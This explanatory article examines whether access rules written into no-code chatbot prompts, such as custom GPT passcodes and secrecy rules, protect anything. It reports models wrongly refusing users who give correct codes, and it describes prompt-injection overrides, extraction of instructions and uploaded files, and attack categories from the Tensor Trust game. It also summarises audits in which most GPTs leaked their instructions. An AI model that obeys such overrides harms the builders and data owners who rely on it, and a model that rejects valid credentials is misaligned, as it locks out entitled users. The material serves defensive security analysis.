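# Security of access rules written into the prompts of no-code chatbots

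## What a no-code chatbot is, and what a rule in its instructions does

A no-code chatbot is a chatbot that someone makes by filling in forms and writing instructions in ordinary language, without programming. The person who makes and publishes it is the builder. The builder works on a no-code platform, which supplies the language model, the chat window and the user accounts. The best-known no-code chatbot is the custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT that a user has configured for a particular purpose. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced custom GPTs in November 2023, and users have since made over 3 million of them, according to *Privacy and Security Threat for OpenAI GPTs* (Wei, Zhao and colleagues, 2025).

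Builders use the instructions to set a task and a tone, and many also put access rules there. Such a rule might tell the chatbot to withhold salary figures from anyone outside the personnel office, or to release a document only to a user who types a code. This is prompt-based access control, in which the builder writes down who may see or do what and relies on the model to apply it. Setting up a rule takes one sentence of English, but whether it protects anything depends on what the platform does with that sentence.

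### The parts of a custom GPT

Suppose a lecturer wants a chatbot that answers students' questions about the problem sets and gives teaching assistants the answer key when they mark. OpenAI's *Creating and editing GPTs* describes two ways to set this up. The lecturer can describe the chatbot in a conversation and let ChatGPT draft the configuration, or fill in the fields by hand.

The most important field holds the instructions, which set out what the GPT should do, how it should respond and what it should avoid in every conversation. The platform places this text, called the system prompt, ahead of the user's messages. For tasks with several steps, OpenAI recommends the form "When X happens → do Y". Gulezian (2025), in *K–12*, a guide for schools on OpenAI's training site, suggests writing as if for a new teammate, with clear roles, examples and "must-do rules". Following this advice, the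 lecturer writes that the assistant should show the answer key when a user types the staff code and must never show it otherwise. The lecturer includes the code in the same paragraph so that the model can compare the user's text with it.

The answer key goes in as an uploaded file, which OpenAI calls knowledge. A GPT takes up to 20 such files of up to 512 MB each. MIT Sloan, the business school of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, warns in its guide to custom GPTs that anyone who uses a GPT will be able to download its files. Carnegie Mellon University's *Use Custom GPTs* advises never uploading passwords or confidential data. A lecturer who has read neither guide has by now stored both a password and a confidential answer key.

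The builder can also let the GPT search the web or run calculations, and can link it to other services through apps or actions. Apps are services that users have connected to ChatGPT themselves. Actions are calls the builder defines to an external API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). According to OpenAI's *GPTs in ChatGPT*, a GPT can have apps or actions but not both. Gulezian thinks many schools will not need actions, though a district with technical staff might use one to connect a GPT to its student information system.

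The last step is sharing the GPT. OpenAI's *Sharing and publishing GPTs* lists levels of access that run from invite-only, through everyone in a workspace (an organisation's managed ChatGPT environment), to anyone with the link and the public GPT Store. The builder also grants permission to chat, to view the settings or to edit. A colleague who can view the settings can read the staff code there directly. MIT Sloan recommends sharing by link for classes, and a public link only gives permission to chat, so students and teaching assistants have the same rights. They have to sign in to ChatGPT first, but OpenAI states that builders cannot view individual conversations, so the lecturer has no direct way of noticing that a student has obtained the key.

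### What builders can make in late 2026

OpenAI is retiring custom GPTs. Personal accounts can no longer create or publish new ones, and affected Enterprise workspaces lost the ability on October 26, 2026. OpenAI plans to retire existing GPTs on December 11, 2026, or on February 11, 2027 for workspaces under FedRAMP (the US government's security programme for cloud services) and those with an approved deferral. The transition depends on where the GPT was built, so a public GPT from an affected Enterprise workspace follows that workspace's transition even for people who use it from a personal account, according to OpenAI's *Custom GPT retirement and migration FAQ*.

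The replacement for GPTs is the plugin, which OpenAI's *Plugins in ChatGPT* describes as a package that can contain skills (reusable instructions) and connected apps. A builder makes one by installing a tool called Plugin Creator and telling it in a chat what the plugin should do, so this still requires no code. Some builders can also migrate an existing GPT. Its instructions become a skill, while custom actions often need rebuilding, as Info Data's *OpenAI manda in pensione i GPT personalizzati* (2026) reports. Users' access does not carry over. According to the notice that enlinea.pe's *ChatGPT* (2026) summarises, the builder has to share the plugin again, either by submitting it to the plugin directory, where OpenAI will not accept every submission, or by sending it to people as a ZIP file. Members of Business and Enterprise workspaces can also share plugins with one another.

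Migration changes an access rule less than it might seem. OpenAI's *Plugin architecture* says that skills "give the model instructions", while a separate component, the MCP server, exposes tools and connects to outside systems. The lecturer's sentence about the staff code therefore still reaches the model as text after migration. The timing does change, because a GPT's instructions apply to every conversation with that GPT, whereas ChatGPT brings in an installed plugin when the request makes it relevant or the user selects it. If a skill is distributed as a ZIP file, a recipient can presumably open the file and read any secret in it. Connected apps are better protected. OpenAI states that a plugin cannot use an app to reach content beyond the permissions of that app's connection, and this limit does not depend on how the builder words the skill.

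In April 2026, OpenAI launched workspace agents, another product for organisations, as a research preview. One example in OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* is an agent that drafts emails to potential customers and updates the sales database. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI launches workspace agents*, users choose which tools and data an agent can reach and which actions need approval, and administrators control who may create and share agents.

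Microsoft has also moved towards organisations. ZDNET's *Microsoft scraps Copilot Pro GPT Builder and removes all user data* reports that in July 2024 the company closed the GPT Builder in its consumer subscription, four months after launch, and said it was shifting its work on GPTs to commercial and enterprise use. Its chatbot-building tool for organisations is Copilot Studio.

### What happens to one message

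A student opens the course assistant and asks for the answer to question 3. Wei and colleagues write the next step as a formula:

r = f(p ⊕ q)

Here p is the lecturer's instructions, q is the student's text, and ⊕ means that the platform joins the two end to end. The language model, f, therefore receives one long text. To produce the reply, r, it computes the probability of each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) given all the tokens so far, P(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁). It uses these probabilities to choose a token, adds it to the text, and repeats until the reply is complete.

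The rule affects the reply through that calculation. Including the sentence about the staff code in p makes a refusal of the student's request more likely, perhaps far more likely. No separate step compares the typed code with the stored one and blocks the reply if they don't match. The student's words are part of the same text and shift the same probabilities, so a clever request to set the rule aside acts on the reply in the same way as the rule itself.

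An ordinary program could guard the same file by checking the code before it gives the model the key. Let k be the answer key, and let c(q) equal 1 if the user has typed the correct code and 0 if not. If c(q) is 1, the program gives the key to the model, and the reply is f(p ⊕ k ⊕ q). If c(q) is 0, the reply is f(p ⊕ q), and the model's input does not contain k. A student without the code can then type anything, and the model still cannot disclose the lecturer's file because it never received it. (It may well solve question 3 unaided, but that is a different problem.) This is enforcement outside the model, because ordinary software makes the access decision and the model cannot change it, whatever the user types. The lecturer's version has no such check. The model has access to the key whoever the user is, and the rule can only make the key less likely to appear in the reply.

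The formula omits earlier messages, passages from the uploaded files and results from outside services, which are also part of the input in a real conversation. Wei and colleagues describe a longer process for an action. The model determines whether the request calls for an external service, uses the builder's descriptions to pick the matching API call, and turns the user's words into structured data. A third-party server then does the work, and the platform includes the result in the reply. The server could run a real check of its own, but no earlier step does, because those steps all depend on the model's reading of text.

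Developers can train a model to follow an instruction hierarchy, which ranks the builder's instructions above the user's when the two conflict. This training changes f and can make the model much more likely to obey p, but it adds no step that grants or denies access. f can also change after the chatbot is built. OpenAI says that when it retires a model, it switches the GPTs that relied on it to a similar current one, and users can pick a different model where several are available. The lecturer tried the staff code in the editor's preview pane on one day with one model, so the result may not hold for another model.

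### Who is asking, and what they may see

The staff code combines authentication, which establishes who a user is, with authorization, which decides what an identified user may see or do. Security practice separates the two. ChatGPT's sign-in handles authentication, at least to the extent of tying a conversation to an account. The sharing settings handle part of authorization by determining which accounts can open the GPT. But the permissions to chat, view settings and edit apply to the GPT as a whole, so they cannot let some of the people who may chat see a file while keeping it from others. The lecturer wants to do this, and the instructions are the only field that seems to allow it.

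A shared code is a weak substitute for either thing. It shows only that the person typing has the code, which a teaching assistant may have forwarded to a friend. GPTs also carry nothing over from previous conversations, so the assistant cannot keep a record of who is staff, and everyone has to type the code again in each new conversation.

Passcodes are only one of the access rules that builders write. On the course assistant, the main kinds would look like this:

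- A passcode rule releases the answer key to anyone who types the staff code.
- A rule about claimed roles releases it to teaching assistants, with no evidence beyond the user's own statement that they are one.
- An identity check has the assistant ask for a name and staff number and compare them with a list. This looks stricter, but the list has to be somewhere the model can read it, usually in the instructions or in another uploaded file.
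- A secrecy rule forbids the assistant to reveal its instructions. Builders write these to stop others from copying their work as well as to protect codes.
- A limit on actions matters once the assistant can change something. If the lecturer had connected it to the marks database, the rule might be to alter a mark only for the course leader.

Any of these can also make the opposite error, a false refusal, which means turning away a legitimate user or rejecting a correct code. For example, a teaching assistant might type the right code in the middle of a long question and be refused. A builder who makes a rule stricter to keep students out may cause more false refusals.

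### Override, extraction and injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model depart from its instructions. It is direct when the user types it. For example, a student uses direct injection by wording a request so that the course assistant displays the answer key without the staff code. The result is an override, meaning the model has broken a rule even though the user lacked the required code or permission.

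Extraction means getting the model to reveal its instructions, a secret in them, or the files that the builder uploaded. When the rule protects an uploaded file, such as the answer key, getting the model to break the rule is also extraction. But a student can instead extract the staff code from the instructions and type it in, and the assistant will then show the key without breaking the lecturer's rule. Making the model stricter about the code doesn't prevent this. The attack is realistic, since Wei and colleagues could extract the instructions of 98.8% of the 10,000 published GPTs they tested.

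An indirect injection is placed in material that the model reads for a task, such as a web page or a document. For example, a teaching assistant might enter the staff code, upload a student's essay and ask for feedback based on the answer key. The student has hidden a line in the essay, in white type on a white page, that gets the model to copy answers from the key into its comments. The teaching assistant skims the feedback and sends it to the student. In the formula, the student's line enters the input through the document, alongside p and q, and f processes all of it together. The passcode rule would not have prevented this leak even if the model had applied it correctly, because the student never opened the chatbot and the teaching assistant, who did, was allowed to see the key.

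## Passcodes written into the instructions

The simplest access rule a builder can write is "grant access only if the user enters the code". The lecturer's staff code works this way. If the user has typed the correct code, the model's reply should contain the protected material. Otherwise, it should contain neither that material nor the code.

A student can get past the rule by extracting the staff code and typing it in, or by an override, in which the model releases the answer key without the code. A reply on OpenAI's community forum, *Prevent users from overriding system prompt*, describes an override of a custom GPT whose instructions allowed it to give security information only to users with the correct password. A short, common phrase got the information without the password. The reply advises builders to keep sensitive material out of the instructions and the files.

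Measuring how often such rules fail requires many rules written by different people, many attempts by different people to break them, and an automatic test of whether each attempt succeeded. An online game met all three requirements in 2023.

### The Tensor Trust game

Toyer, Watkins and colleagues (2023), in *Tensor Trust*, describe a game in which each player owns a virtual bank account and a language model guards it. The player writes an opening instruction, chooses an access code and writes a closing instruction. The game puts whatever a visitor types between the two instructions, so the model computes

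r = f(d₁ ⊕ q ⊕ d₂)

where d₁ and d₂ are the owner's instructions and q is the visitor's text. The visitor gets in if the reply r consists of the words "access granted". Attackers choose another player's account and submit a text without seeing the instructions or the code. A successful attack takes part of the owner's balance, and a failed one earns the owner a small sum.

Toyer and colleagues included an access code because a real application has to serve some users. Without one, players could have protected their accounts by telling the model never to grant access. The game therefore runs the owner's code through each new defence and accepts the code only if the model grants access. The code also makes both kinds of failure possible, since the model can reveal the code or be talked into granting access without it. In Gandalf, a similar game described in *Gandalf the Red* (2025), players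 get a model to reveal a password and then enter it in a separate field. Talking the model into granting access would gain them nothing, so extraction is the only failure that counts.

The first published Tensor Trust dataset contains 126,808 attacks and 46,457 defences written by players, or 69,906 attacks and nearly 40,000 defences after duplicates are removed. The defences resemble what a careful builder might write. Players stated the rule plainly, told the model that it was a secure login system, warned it not to obey the visitor, marked where the visitor's text began and ended, or repeated the rule several times. One player listed forms in which the model must not disclose the password, including poems, chat logs and programs in many languages. Many players put the code itself in the instructions, and attackers learned to extract it and then enter it.

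Toyer and colleagues sorted 3,912 successful attacks with a topic model, a statistical method that groups texts by the words they share. In the largest group, with 374 attacks, players directly asked or ordered the model to give up its instructions or grant access. Another 304 attacks began with long runs of repeated characters, which seemed to make the model treat the owner's instruction as unrelated text. Others used role play, creative writing or a false claim that the owner's instructions had been unclear. These counts are rough. Most players began with direct requests, then took up a particular role play, and later added a rare token that GPT-3.5 Turbo, the game's original model, handled badly. Owners could read the attacks against them, so players soon copied methods that worked.

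### How the test cases were chosen

Toyer and colleagues used these records to build two benchmarks (fixed sets of cases for comparing models), one with 775 override cases and the other with 569 extraction cases. Each case pairs a defence with an attack, usually by players who never faced each other in the game.

The researchers first dropped near-duplicate defences. They also dropped defences with long codes, because some players had chosen codes that were themselves prompt injections. They then tested each remaining defence with its correct code on three reference models: PaLM 2, Claude Instant 1.2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo. They kept a defence only if at least two of the three granted access. This left 3,839 defences.

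The candidates for the override set were 1,586 attacks that had beaten at least one account without containing its code and that players had used against more than one account. The candidates for the extraction set were 2,326 attacks that made the model print the code or after which the attacker immediately entered it. The researchers paired attacks and defences at random, kept pairs in which the attack fooled at least two of the three reference models, and removed unsuitable cases by hand.

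This selection largely determines the reference models' scores. At most one of the three could resist any given case when the researchers chose it, so their robustness scores (the shares of attacks they resist) should not add up to much more than 100%. On the override set they add up to 74.5%. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score of 18.4% therefore doesn't mean that four in five attacks on GPT-3.5 accounts succeeded. The filter also partly explains why it accepts correct codes so often. The comparison is fairer for the other models, though players wrote both the attacks and the defences mainly with GPT-3.5 Turbo in mind.

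The extraction score also misses some leaks because it counts only replies that contain the code word for word. A model can also leak the code by translating it or giving it away in a riddle. One reply hinted at the code by asking for the loser of the 2018 World Cup final. When Toyer and colleagues asked GPT-4 to spot direct and indirect leaks in a separate set of replies, it missed about 16% of the leaks. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) reports that even when a model correctly refuses to reveal a secret, its harmless replies carry some information about it. An attacking model trained to exploit this recovered full US Social Security numbers from agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

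### Robustness and correct codes

The table gives the 2023 scores as percentages. None of the models in it are current, and developers have since trained newer ones to follow the builder's instructions more closely, which affects their scores on tests derived from the game. The old scores still show how the two measures interact.

| Model | Override attacks resisted | Correct codes accepted (override set) | Extraction attacks resisted | Correct codes accepted (extraction set) |
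|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (reference) | 18.4 | 89.2 | 12.3 | 91.1 |
| Claude Instant 1.2 (reference) | 45.9 | 77.6 | 42.1 | 81.8 |
| PaLM 2 (reference) | 10.2 | 89.3 | 12.1 | 89.5 |
| GPT-4 | 84.3 | 81.7 | 69.1 | 89.5 |
| Claude 2 | 53.1 | 52.7 | 50.9 | 53.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 66.1 | 19.1 | 44.9 | 17.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 49.4 | 27.2 | 30.0 | 25.6 |
| Llama 2 70B | 50.1 | 45.4 | 18.1 | 51.6 |
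| CodeLlama 34B | 41.1 | 63.7 | 33.3 | 69.6 |

A chatbot that refuses every request would resist 100% of override attacks and accept no correct codes. Llama 2 7B came fairly close. It had the second-highest resistance, after GPT-4, but rejected about four in five correct codes. The much larger Llama 2 70B accepted more than twice as many correct codes but resisted fewer attacks. Someone choosing between the two Llama models by the first column alone would pick the smaller one, which would have locked out most of the teaching assistants.

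Some models refused the owner for the same reason they refused attackers, so part of their robustness came from not applying the rule at all. Llama 2 7B rejected one valid code on the grounds that it would be unethical to deny someone access because of their answer to a question. When a defence cast Claude as a named security system, it insisted that it was only a chatbot called Claude. Claude 2 also tended to treat the true code as an attack. Refusals could also cause leaks, because the Llama chat models often explained them at length and revealed parts of the instructions. This probably helps explain why Llama 2 70B resisted only 18.1% of extraction attacks.

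GPT-4 did well on both measures, so a better model can improve both at once. It still rejected 18.3% of correct codes on the override set, and 15.7% of the attacks succeeded.

Later models still refused some users who gave the correct password. In *Evaluating Language Model Reasoning about Confidential Information*, Sam, Robey and colleagues (2025) tested models on 500 scenarios, each with a password, a piece of confidential information, and two requests, only one of which included the password. Without an attack, GPT-4o withheld the information from every user who lacked the password, but released it in only 83.4% of the requests that included it. OpenAI's o3 released it in 90.2% of those requests and Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95.4%. At GPT-4o's rate, if twenty teaching assistants each entered the staff code ten times while marking, they would get about 33 refusals in total.

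These figures may overstate the models' performance, because Sam and colleagues added examples of a correct acceptance and a correct refusal to each prompt, which they found reduced needless refusals by the GPT models. But the test required replies to give the exact wording of the protected information and not mention the password, so some of the failures may not have been refusals. Others clearly were, as when GPT-4o refused a user who gave the right phrase but said only that they believed it was right. A program that compares two strings would have accepted the phrase despite the user's hesitation.

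Sam and colleagues then wrapped the requests in a fixed attack text, which told the model to comply with everything and denied that any password rule applied. Models failed in opposite directions:

- GPT-4o still gave nothing to users without the password, but its acceptance of correct passwords fell to 37.8%.
- Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 95.8% of correct passwords but protected the information and the password in only 40.4% of the requests without one.
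- Gemini 2.5 Pro kept both figures above 95%, and o3 stayed at 100% and 90.2%. When the researchers used a different attack, which adds a computer-generated string to the request, o3's acceptance of correct passwords dropped to 64.4%.

Few teaching assistants would surround a valid code with attack text, so the 37.8% figure is not an estimate of what staff would experience. It shows that GPT-4o's decision depended heavily on the words around the password. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results indicate that the trade-off is avoidable, but a builder can't tell from a chatbot's refusals alone whether it is applying the rule or refusing anything that looks suspicious.

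Hiding a code also remains difficult for many current models. In *Eight in Ten LLMs Leak System-Prompt Secrets*, Zoppi Serpa, Rocha and Pedrini (2026) gave 363 models a random 16-character code and told them never to reveal it. An AI agent, steered by a researcher, then tried to extract the code and succeeded with 296 of them. This was often easy, and 116 models disclosed the code when translating their instructions into French. Of the remaining models, 17 could not be tested properly and 50 never revealed the code, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

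A disclosure in this experiment means that the model revealed the code at least once, which is all an attacker needs. If the model kept the code, that shows only that the agent's methods failed. The code also had no stated purpose, and a model might treat a code labelled as a bank password differently. Most importantly, the rule had no legitimate user. A model that refused every request would have passed, so the lecturer can't use the 50 successes to estimate how many teaching assistants would get in.

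### Attacks over eight months

The benchmarks compare models on selected cases, while *What Victims Take Away* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) examines what happened to the accounts themselves. It uses a larger release of Tensor Trust data, with 563,349 attack records from June 2023 to February 2024. Many were players' tests of their own defences or trials in a practice area. Of the 415,644 attacks on other players, 7.9% succeeded.

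The 7.9% success rate includes both overrides and, probably, uses of codes that players had already extracted. Of roughly 33,000 successes, 18,817 came from texts of at least 40 characters that did not contain the owner's code, which Chen and colleagues treat as overrides. The other 14,000 or so were shorter or included the code, as one would expect from players who already had it. An extraction counts as a failure because the reply reveals the code without granting access. Yet in 68% of the cases where a player first received an attack that leaked the code, the attacker entered it within an hour and took the money. The 7.9% therefore understates how many attacks helped the attacker.

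The game shows owners the full text of every attack against them, along with the model's reply, so that they can repair their defences. Owners can also reuse the attacks that succeed. Within a week, they had used 10.0% of the attacks that had beaten them against somebody else. To check that owners weren't simply picking up whatever was popular, Chen and colleagues looked at texts that other players were sending to similar accounts at the same time but that had not reached the owner. Owners used 0.03% of those. They reused only 1.0% of the attacks that failed because the reply began with "access granted" but added further words.

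Players who were already attacking others did most of the copying. Seeing a successful attack seldom led players to start attacking, but it gave active attackers better texts to use. Texts that players had received before first using them succeeded 16.4% of the time, compared with 4.1% for texts they were the first to submit. Players kept the texts that worked, which presumably explains some of this gap.

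Owners also repaired their defences, but they returned within a week after only 27% of breaches. They changed the defence in 78% of those cases, usually with new instructions. Overall, 21% of breaches led to a changed defence.

The changes helped. Chen and colleagues grouped near-identical texts into families and followed the family that had caused each breach. Later attacks from that family succeeded against the owner 52% of the time before the change and 22% afterwards. Against other players, the same families succeeded about as often in both periods. A more careful estimate uses only the 203 breaches with attacks on both the owner and other players in both periods. It shows that the success rate fell by 24.5 percentage points more against the owner than against other players (95% interval 13.3 to 36.2). This is weaker evidence than an experiment would provide, because owners decided when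 to revise and attackers decided whether to return.

After owners rewrote their instructions, the exact text that had caused the breach still worked 36% of the time, down from 86%. These owners had seen that text, but the builder of a custom GPT cannot view users' conversations, and so would have to revise a rule without knowing what had got past it, or even that it had failed.

### Repeated attempts

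An attacker rarely stops after one message. If each try succeeds with probability p and the tries are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, and the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

At the game's overall success rate, p = 0.079, an attacker has about a 56% chance (1 − 0.921¹⁰) of succeeding at least once in ten tries, and about a 92% chance in thirty. A rule that stops more than nine attacks in ten would then probably fail against one student who spent an evening trying.

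Real tries are not independent, however. Sending the same text again to the same defence usually produces much the same reply, particularly in Tensor Trust, which set the model to vary its answers as little as possible, so repeating a failed attack thirty times is little more likely to work than sending it once. But an attacker who learns from each reply can do considerably better than the formula predicts. After a player first received an attack that narrowly failed because the reply went on after "access granted", the same attacker got into that player's account with an override within the next hour in 58% of cases, almost always with a different text. Once an attack has extracted the code, the attacker can simply enter it on the next try.

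The value of p also differs between defences, and averaging over them exaggerates the danger to a typical one. Suppose that nine accounts in ten fall to 1% of attacks and the tenth falls to 70%. The average success rate is still 7.9%:

0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.70 = 0.079

But ten independent tries at a randomly chosen account now succeed at least once about 19% of the time, and thirty tries about 33%. Repeated tries almost certainly succeed against the weak account but fail against most of the others. These proportions are invented, but Zoppi Serpa and colleagues saw a similar pattern across models. Their agent got the code from many models with a single message. Later, when the agent mainly targeted models that had not yet disclosed the code, about 2,700 conversations produced one more success. If p had been 0.079 for every model, those conversations would have produced over 200 successes.

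The lecturer can't tell from a few failed attacks in the preview pane which kind of defence the course assistant has. Even the weak account in the example withstands three independent tries about 3% of the time, and if only 20% of attacks succeed against an account, it withstands all three about half the time. The number of tries, n, also grows with every message from every student. The GPT keeps no memory between conversations, so it cannot count wrong codes across them and lock anyone out.

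A student who extracts the staff code can also share it with the whole class, who then only need to type it in. Changing the code every week would limit how long a stolen one works, but not as tightly as a one-time code checked by software would. The text that extracted the old code may well extract the new one too.

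## Extracting instructions and files from published chatbots

Tensor Trust players wrote their instructions expecting strangers to attack them, but most builders of published GPTs don't seem to expect attacks. Of the 10,000 GPTs that Wei and colleagues tested, only 2,157 appeared to have any wording against disclosing their instructions. Without such wording, a GPT will probably treat a request for its instructions like any other request.

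Three audits of custom GPTs measured how often such requests succeed. The researchers used ordinary ChatGPT accounts, which gave them the same access as a student who opens the course assistant.

### The three audits

Yu, Shu and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing Prompt Injection Risks in 200+ Custom GPTs*, tested 216 GPTs, 16 made by OpenAI and 200 from an online directory. With up to three attempts per GPT, they obtained the instructions of 210 (97.2%). They also tried to get uploaded files from 24 GPTs and succeeded with all of them. This sample is small, and even if the true success rate were 88%, they would succeed with all 24 about 5% of the time.

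Wei and colleagues drew their 10,000 GPTs from a list of 100,000, choosing at random within three bands of popularity. They ran the tests between July and October 2024 in three phases, and a GPT went on to the next phase only if it had withstood the one before:

1. Direct requests for the instructions worked on 9,515 GPTs.
2. Requests that disguised the aim as another task, such as proofreading or translation, worked on 161 of the remaining 485. The researchers then adapted these requests by hand and obtained the instructions of another 217.
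3. For the last 107, they held longer conversations about what the GPT did and how, and then asked for help in writing instructions for a similar chatbot. This produced a close imitation of 54.

The paper's headline figure of 98.8% covers the first two phases. Except in the manual work, a phase counted as failed after ten unsuccessful tries.

For *A Large-Scale Empirical Analysis of Custom GPTs' Vulnerabilities in the OpenAI Ecosystem*, Ogundoyin, Ikram and colleagues (2025) sent each GPT one fixed request for its instructions and recorded whether it leaked them. The share that did ranged from 88.5% of image-generation GPTs to 95.3% of programming GPTs. They also published the study as *Unsafe by Design?* (2025) in the proceedings of a privacy workshop, so the two titles count as one audit.

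The paper's leak rates cover fewer GPTs than its full sample of 14,904. The two biggest categories together hold more than 10,000 GPTs, but the paper reports results for only 200 in each. The counts for all nine categories add up to 4,318 leaks among about 4,648 GPTs. This matches the 92.9% leak rate in the body of the paper, though the abstract gives 92.2%.

| Audit | GPTs tested | Tries per GPT | Instructions obtained |
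|---|---|---|---|
| Ogundoyin and colleagues | about 4,648 | 1 | 92.9% |
| Wei and colleagues, direct requests only | 10,000 | up to 10 | 95.1% |
| Yu and colleagues | 216 | up to 3 | 97.2% |
| Wei and colleagues, direct and disguised requests | 10,000 | up to 10 per phase, then more by hand | 98.8% |

Much of the difference between the two larger audits probably comes from the number of attempts, since some GPTs that refuse the first request disclose their instructions on the fifth. Yu and colleagues got a higher disclosure rate with three tries than Wei and colleagues did with ten direct requests, but chance alone could move the result from Yu and colleagues' sample of 216 GPTs by about two percentage points either way. That sample also included many GPTs with Code Interpreter, a tool that lets the model write and run programs. All 120 of those disclosed their instructions, compared with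 90 of the 96 without it.

The wording of a request can matter far more than the number of tries. *When AI Meets the Web* (2025) examined chatbots on live websites. A user message that simply asked for the system prompt succeeded in only 1% of cases. A reply counted as a leak if it contained at least three sentences that looked like instructions, whether verbatim or paraphrased. These chatbots ran on other platforms, so the 1% figure does not measure how often custom GPTs leak their prompts.

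### Whether the extracted text was genuine

A language model can make up plausible instructions, and none of the three teams had the builders' originals to compare with. Wei and colleagues ran several checks for invented text, but the papers by Yu and colleagues and by Ogundoyin and colleagues describe none.

They first looked for the standard sentence that OpenAI puts before every builder's instructions. Finding it is weak evidence by itself because the sentence is the same for all GPTs. Yu and colleagues sometimes received a reply that contained OpenAI's standard opening but none of the builder's text, and such a reply would pass this check.

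In a second, stronger check, Wei and colleagues chose 500 of the GPTs that had revealed their instructions when asked directly, extracted the instructions of each three times with different requests, and compared the results. For 80.5% of them, the versions scored above 90% on three measures of similarity. Invented text would probably have changed between attempts. Many mismatches had harmless causes, such as a reply that also included OpenAI's instructions for its tools.

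The researchers used the instructions they had obtained by hand to build copies of 50 GPTs, then asked each copy and its original the same questions. They scored how similar the replies were in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. Replies from a copy and its original scored 0.814 on average, only slightly less than the 0.825 for two replies from the same original, which differ because the model varies its answers.

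The third phase needs a more cautious reading. The imitations scored 0.768, against 0.808 for two replies from the same original, and shared noticeably fewer words with the original. Wei and colleagues discarded the poorer imitations and kept 54. They report reconstructing about half of the most resistant GPTs, by which they mean reproducing the behaviour, and they may never have seen the builders' wording. An imitation of the course assistant would help with problem sets but would be very unlikely to contain the staff code, because the assistant's ordinary answers don't depend on what the code is.

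### What the rates say about newer models

The audits describe GPTs as they ran between 2023 and early 2025. OpenAI has since moved GPTs to other models, and Wei and colleagues warn that such updates may change their results. The 98.8% figure is therefore a good estimate for the GPTs they sampled in 2024, but not for today's GPTs, and even less so for plugins.

Tests from 2026 had mixed results. In *Just Ask* (2026), AI agents extracted system prompts from all 41 commercial and open models tested. OpenAI's GPT models were the hardest to extract from, typically taking four or more turns, and GPT-5.2 Codex took eleven. The researchers did not have the original prompts, so they judged success by whether repeated extractions agreed. In the test by Zoppi Serpa and colleagues, however, 50 models, including some of the newest, did not reveal their code. A single direct request probably works less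 often on the newest models than it did in 2024. Neither test used instructions written by GPT builders, so neither shows how often a patient attacker would succeed against a published GPT.

A recent paper may still test an older model. *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings* (November 2026) uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024, as its representative target.

### Uploaded files

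The lecturer's answer key is a file, and files can leak in ways that have nothing to do with the instructions. Shen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *When GPT Spills the Tea*, collected public data on 651,022 GPTs, of which 23.8% had uploaded files. They also recorded the messages between OpenAI's servers and the user's browser while they chatted with 1,466 GPTs. They found five routes by which information about the files got out:

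- The GPT Store's public data included the number and types of a GPT's files.
- When a user opened a conversation, the server sent the browser the files' titles and sizes.
- When a GPT searched its files, the server sent the browser their full text, even though the chat window showed only the reply. This affected 55.3% of the files in the GPTs they tested.
- Code Interpreter let users download the original files.
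- The model itself could name or reproduce files in its replies.

Through the search route, the server sent a GPT's files from smallest to largest, stopping at about 100,000 tokens in total. A short answer key would usually have been among the first files sent. Even a blank message set off the same traffic.

Shen and colleagues tested downloads on 450 randomly chosen GPTs with files. They obtained original files from 284 of the 296 with Code Interpreter on and from none of the 154 with it off. A rule in the platform's software allowed only the builder to download an uploaded file. But Code Interpreter put the files in a temporary workspace where the model could copy them, and the rule did not cover the copies. A check outside the model can therefore also fail if it covers only one way of reaching the data. OpenAI could correct such a mistake for all GPTs at once, whereas each builder has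 to correct a faulty instruction separately.

Yu and colleagues also obtained files from all ten of the GPTs they tried without Code Interpreter. This is consistent with the 0 out of 154 because Shen and colleagues counted downloads of the original file, while Yu and colleagues also accepted the contents as text in the reply. A student who wants the answer to question 3 needs only the text. Switching off Code Interpreter prevents the download but may leave the answer key readable.

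Earlier studies of file leaks may have counted some false successes. Shen and colleagues checked GPTs' answers about their own files against the real titles in the server's messages. The answers were 84.2% accurate with Code Interpreter on and 65.4% accurate with it off. Some GPTs listed only part of their files, and others gave made-up titles. According to Shen and colleagues, a 2024 study of 1,000 GPTs reported a 41.2% success rate. There is some doubt about that figure because researchers at the time commonly treated a file name in a reply as proof of a leak.

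*GPT Store Mining and Analysis* (2024) also describes a leak between GPTs. When one user opened several GPTs in the same period, the platform ran them in a shared workspace, and the last one opened could read the others' files. An attacker could build a GPT, open it after the target, and use it to look through the target's files without sending the target's model a request it could refuse.

Shen and colleagues reported their findings to OpenAI, which acknowledged them, but they do not say which routes OpenAI closed. *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs* (December 2025) gives another example of an attack on an uploaded file, in a GPT called Grimoire.

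### Does defensive wording help?

Many builders try to prevent leaks by forbidding them in the prompt. Wei and colleagues divide these defences into three levels: primitive defences fail against direct requests, adequate ones withstand direct requests but fail against disguised ones, and fortified ones withstand both. Of the 2,157 GPTs they counted as having defensive wording, 77.5% failed against direct requests.

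They then compared the wording of the defences that had failed early with the wording of those that had lasted longer:

- The weakest usually consisted of a bare order not to reveal the instructions.
- Better ones also listed examples of requests to refuse and gave a fixed reply to use.
- The best, which gave way only to requests adapted by hand, could also describe suspicious behaviour and tell the model to give the fixed reply whenever a user strayed from the GPT's subject.

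Longer defences also tended to last longer, but some GPTs disclosed their instructions in response to a request that those instructions listed as forbidden.

These are correlations, because Wei and colleagues didn't assign the defensive wording to GPTs at random. A builder who writes two paragraphs of defence may also have switched off Code Interpreter, or the GPT may cover a narrower subject, which makes an unusual request stand out. Either could make the GPT more resistant even if the wording had no effect.

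The researchers probably also overstated how well defensive wording works. Their percentages add up only if all 485 GPTs that withstood direct requests are among the 2,157 with defensive wording. But the researchers never extracted the original instructions of 107 of those 485, so they could hardly have read the wording there and presumably inferred it from the refusals. Without those 107, the share of GPTs with defensive wording that gave way to direct requests rises from 77.5% to 81.6%. The same sums imply that all 7,843 GPTs without defensive wording gave way, so the wording seems likely to help somewhat, at least against the simplest attacks.

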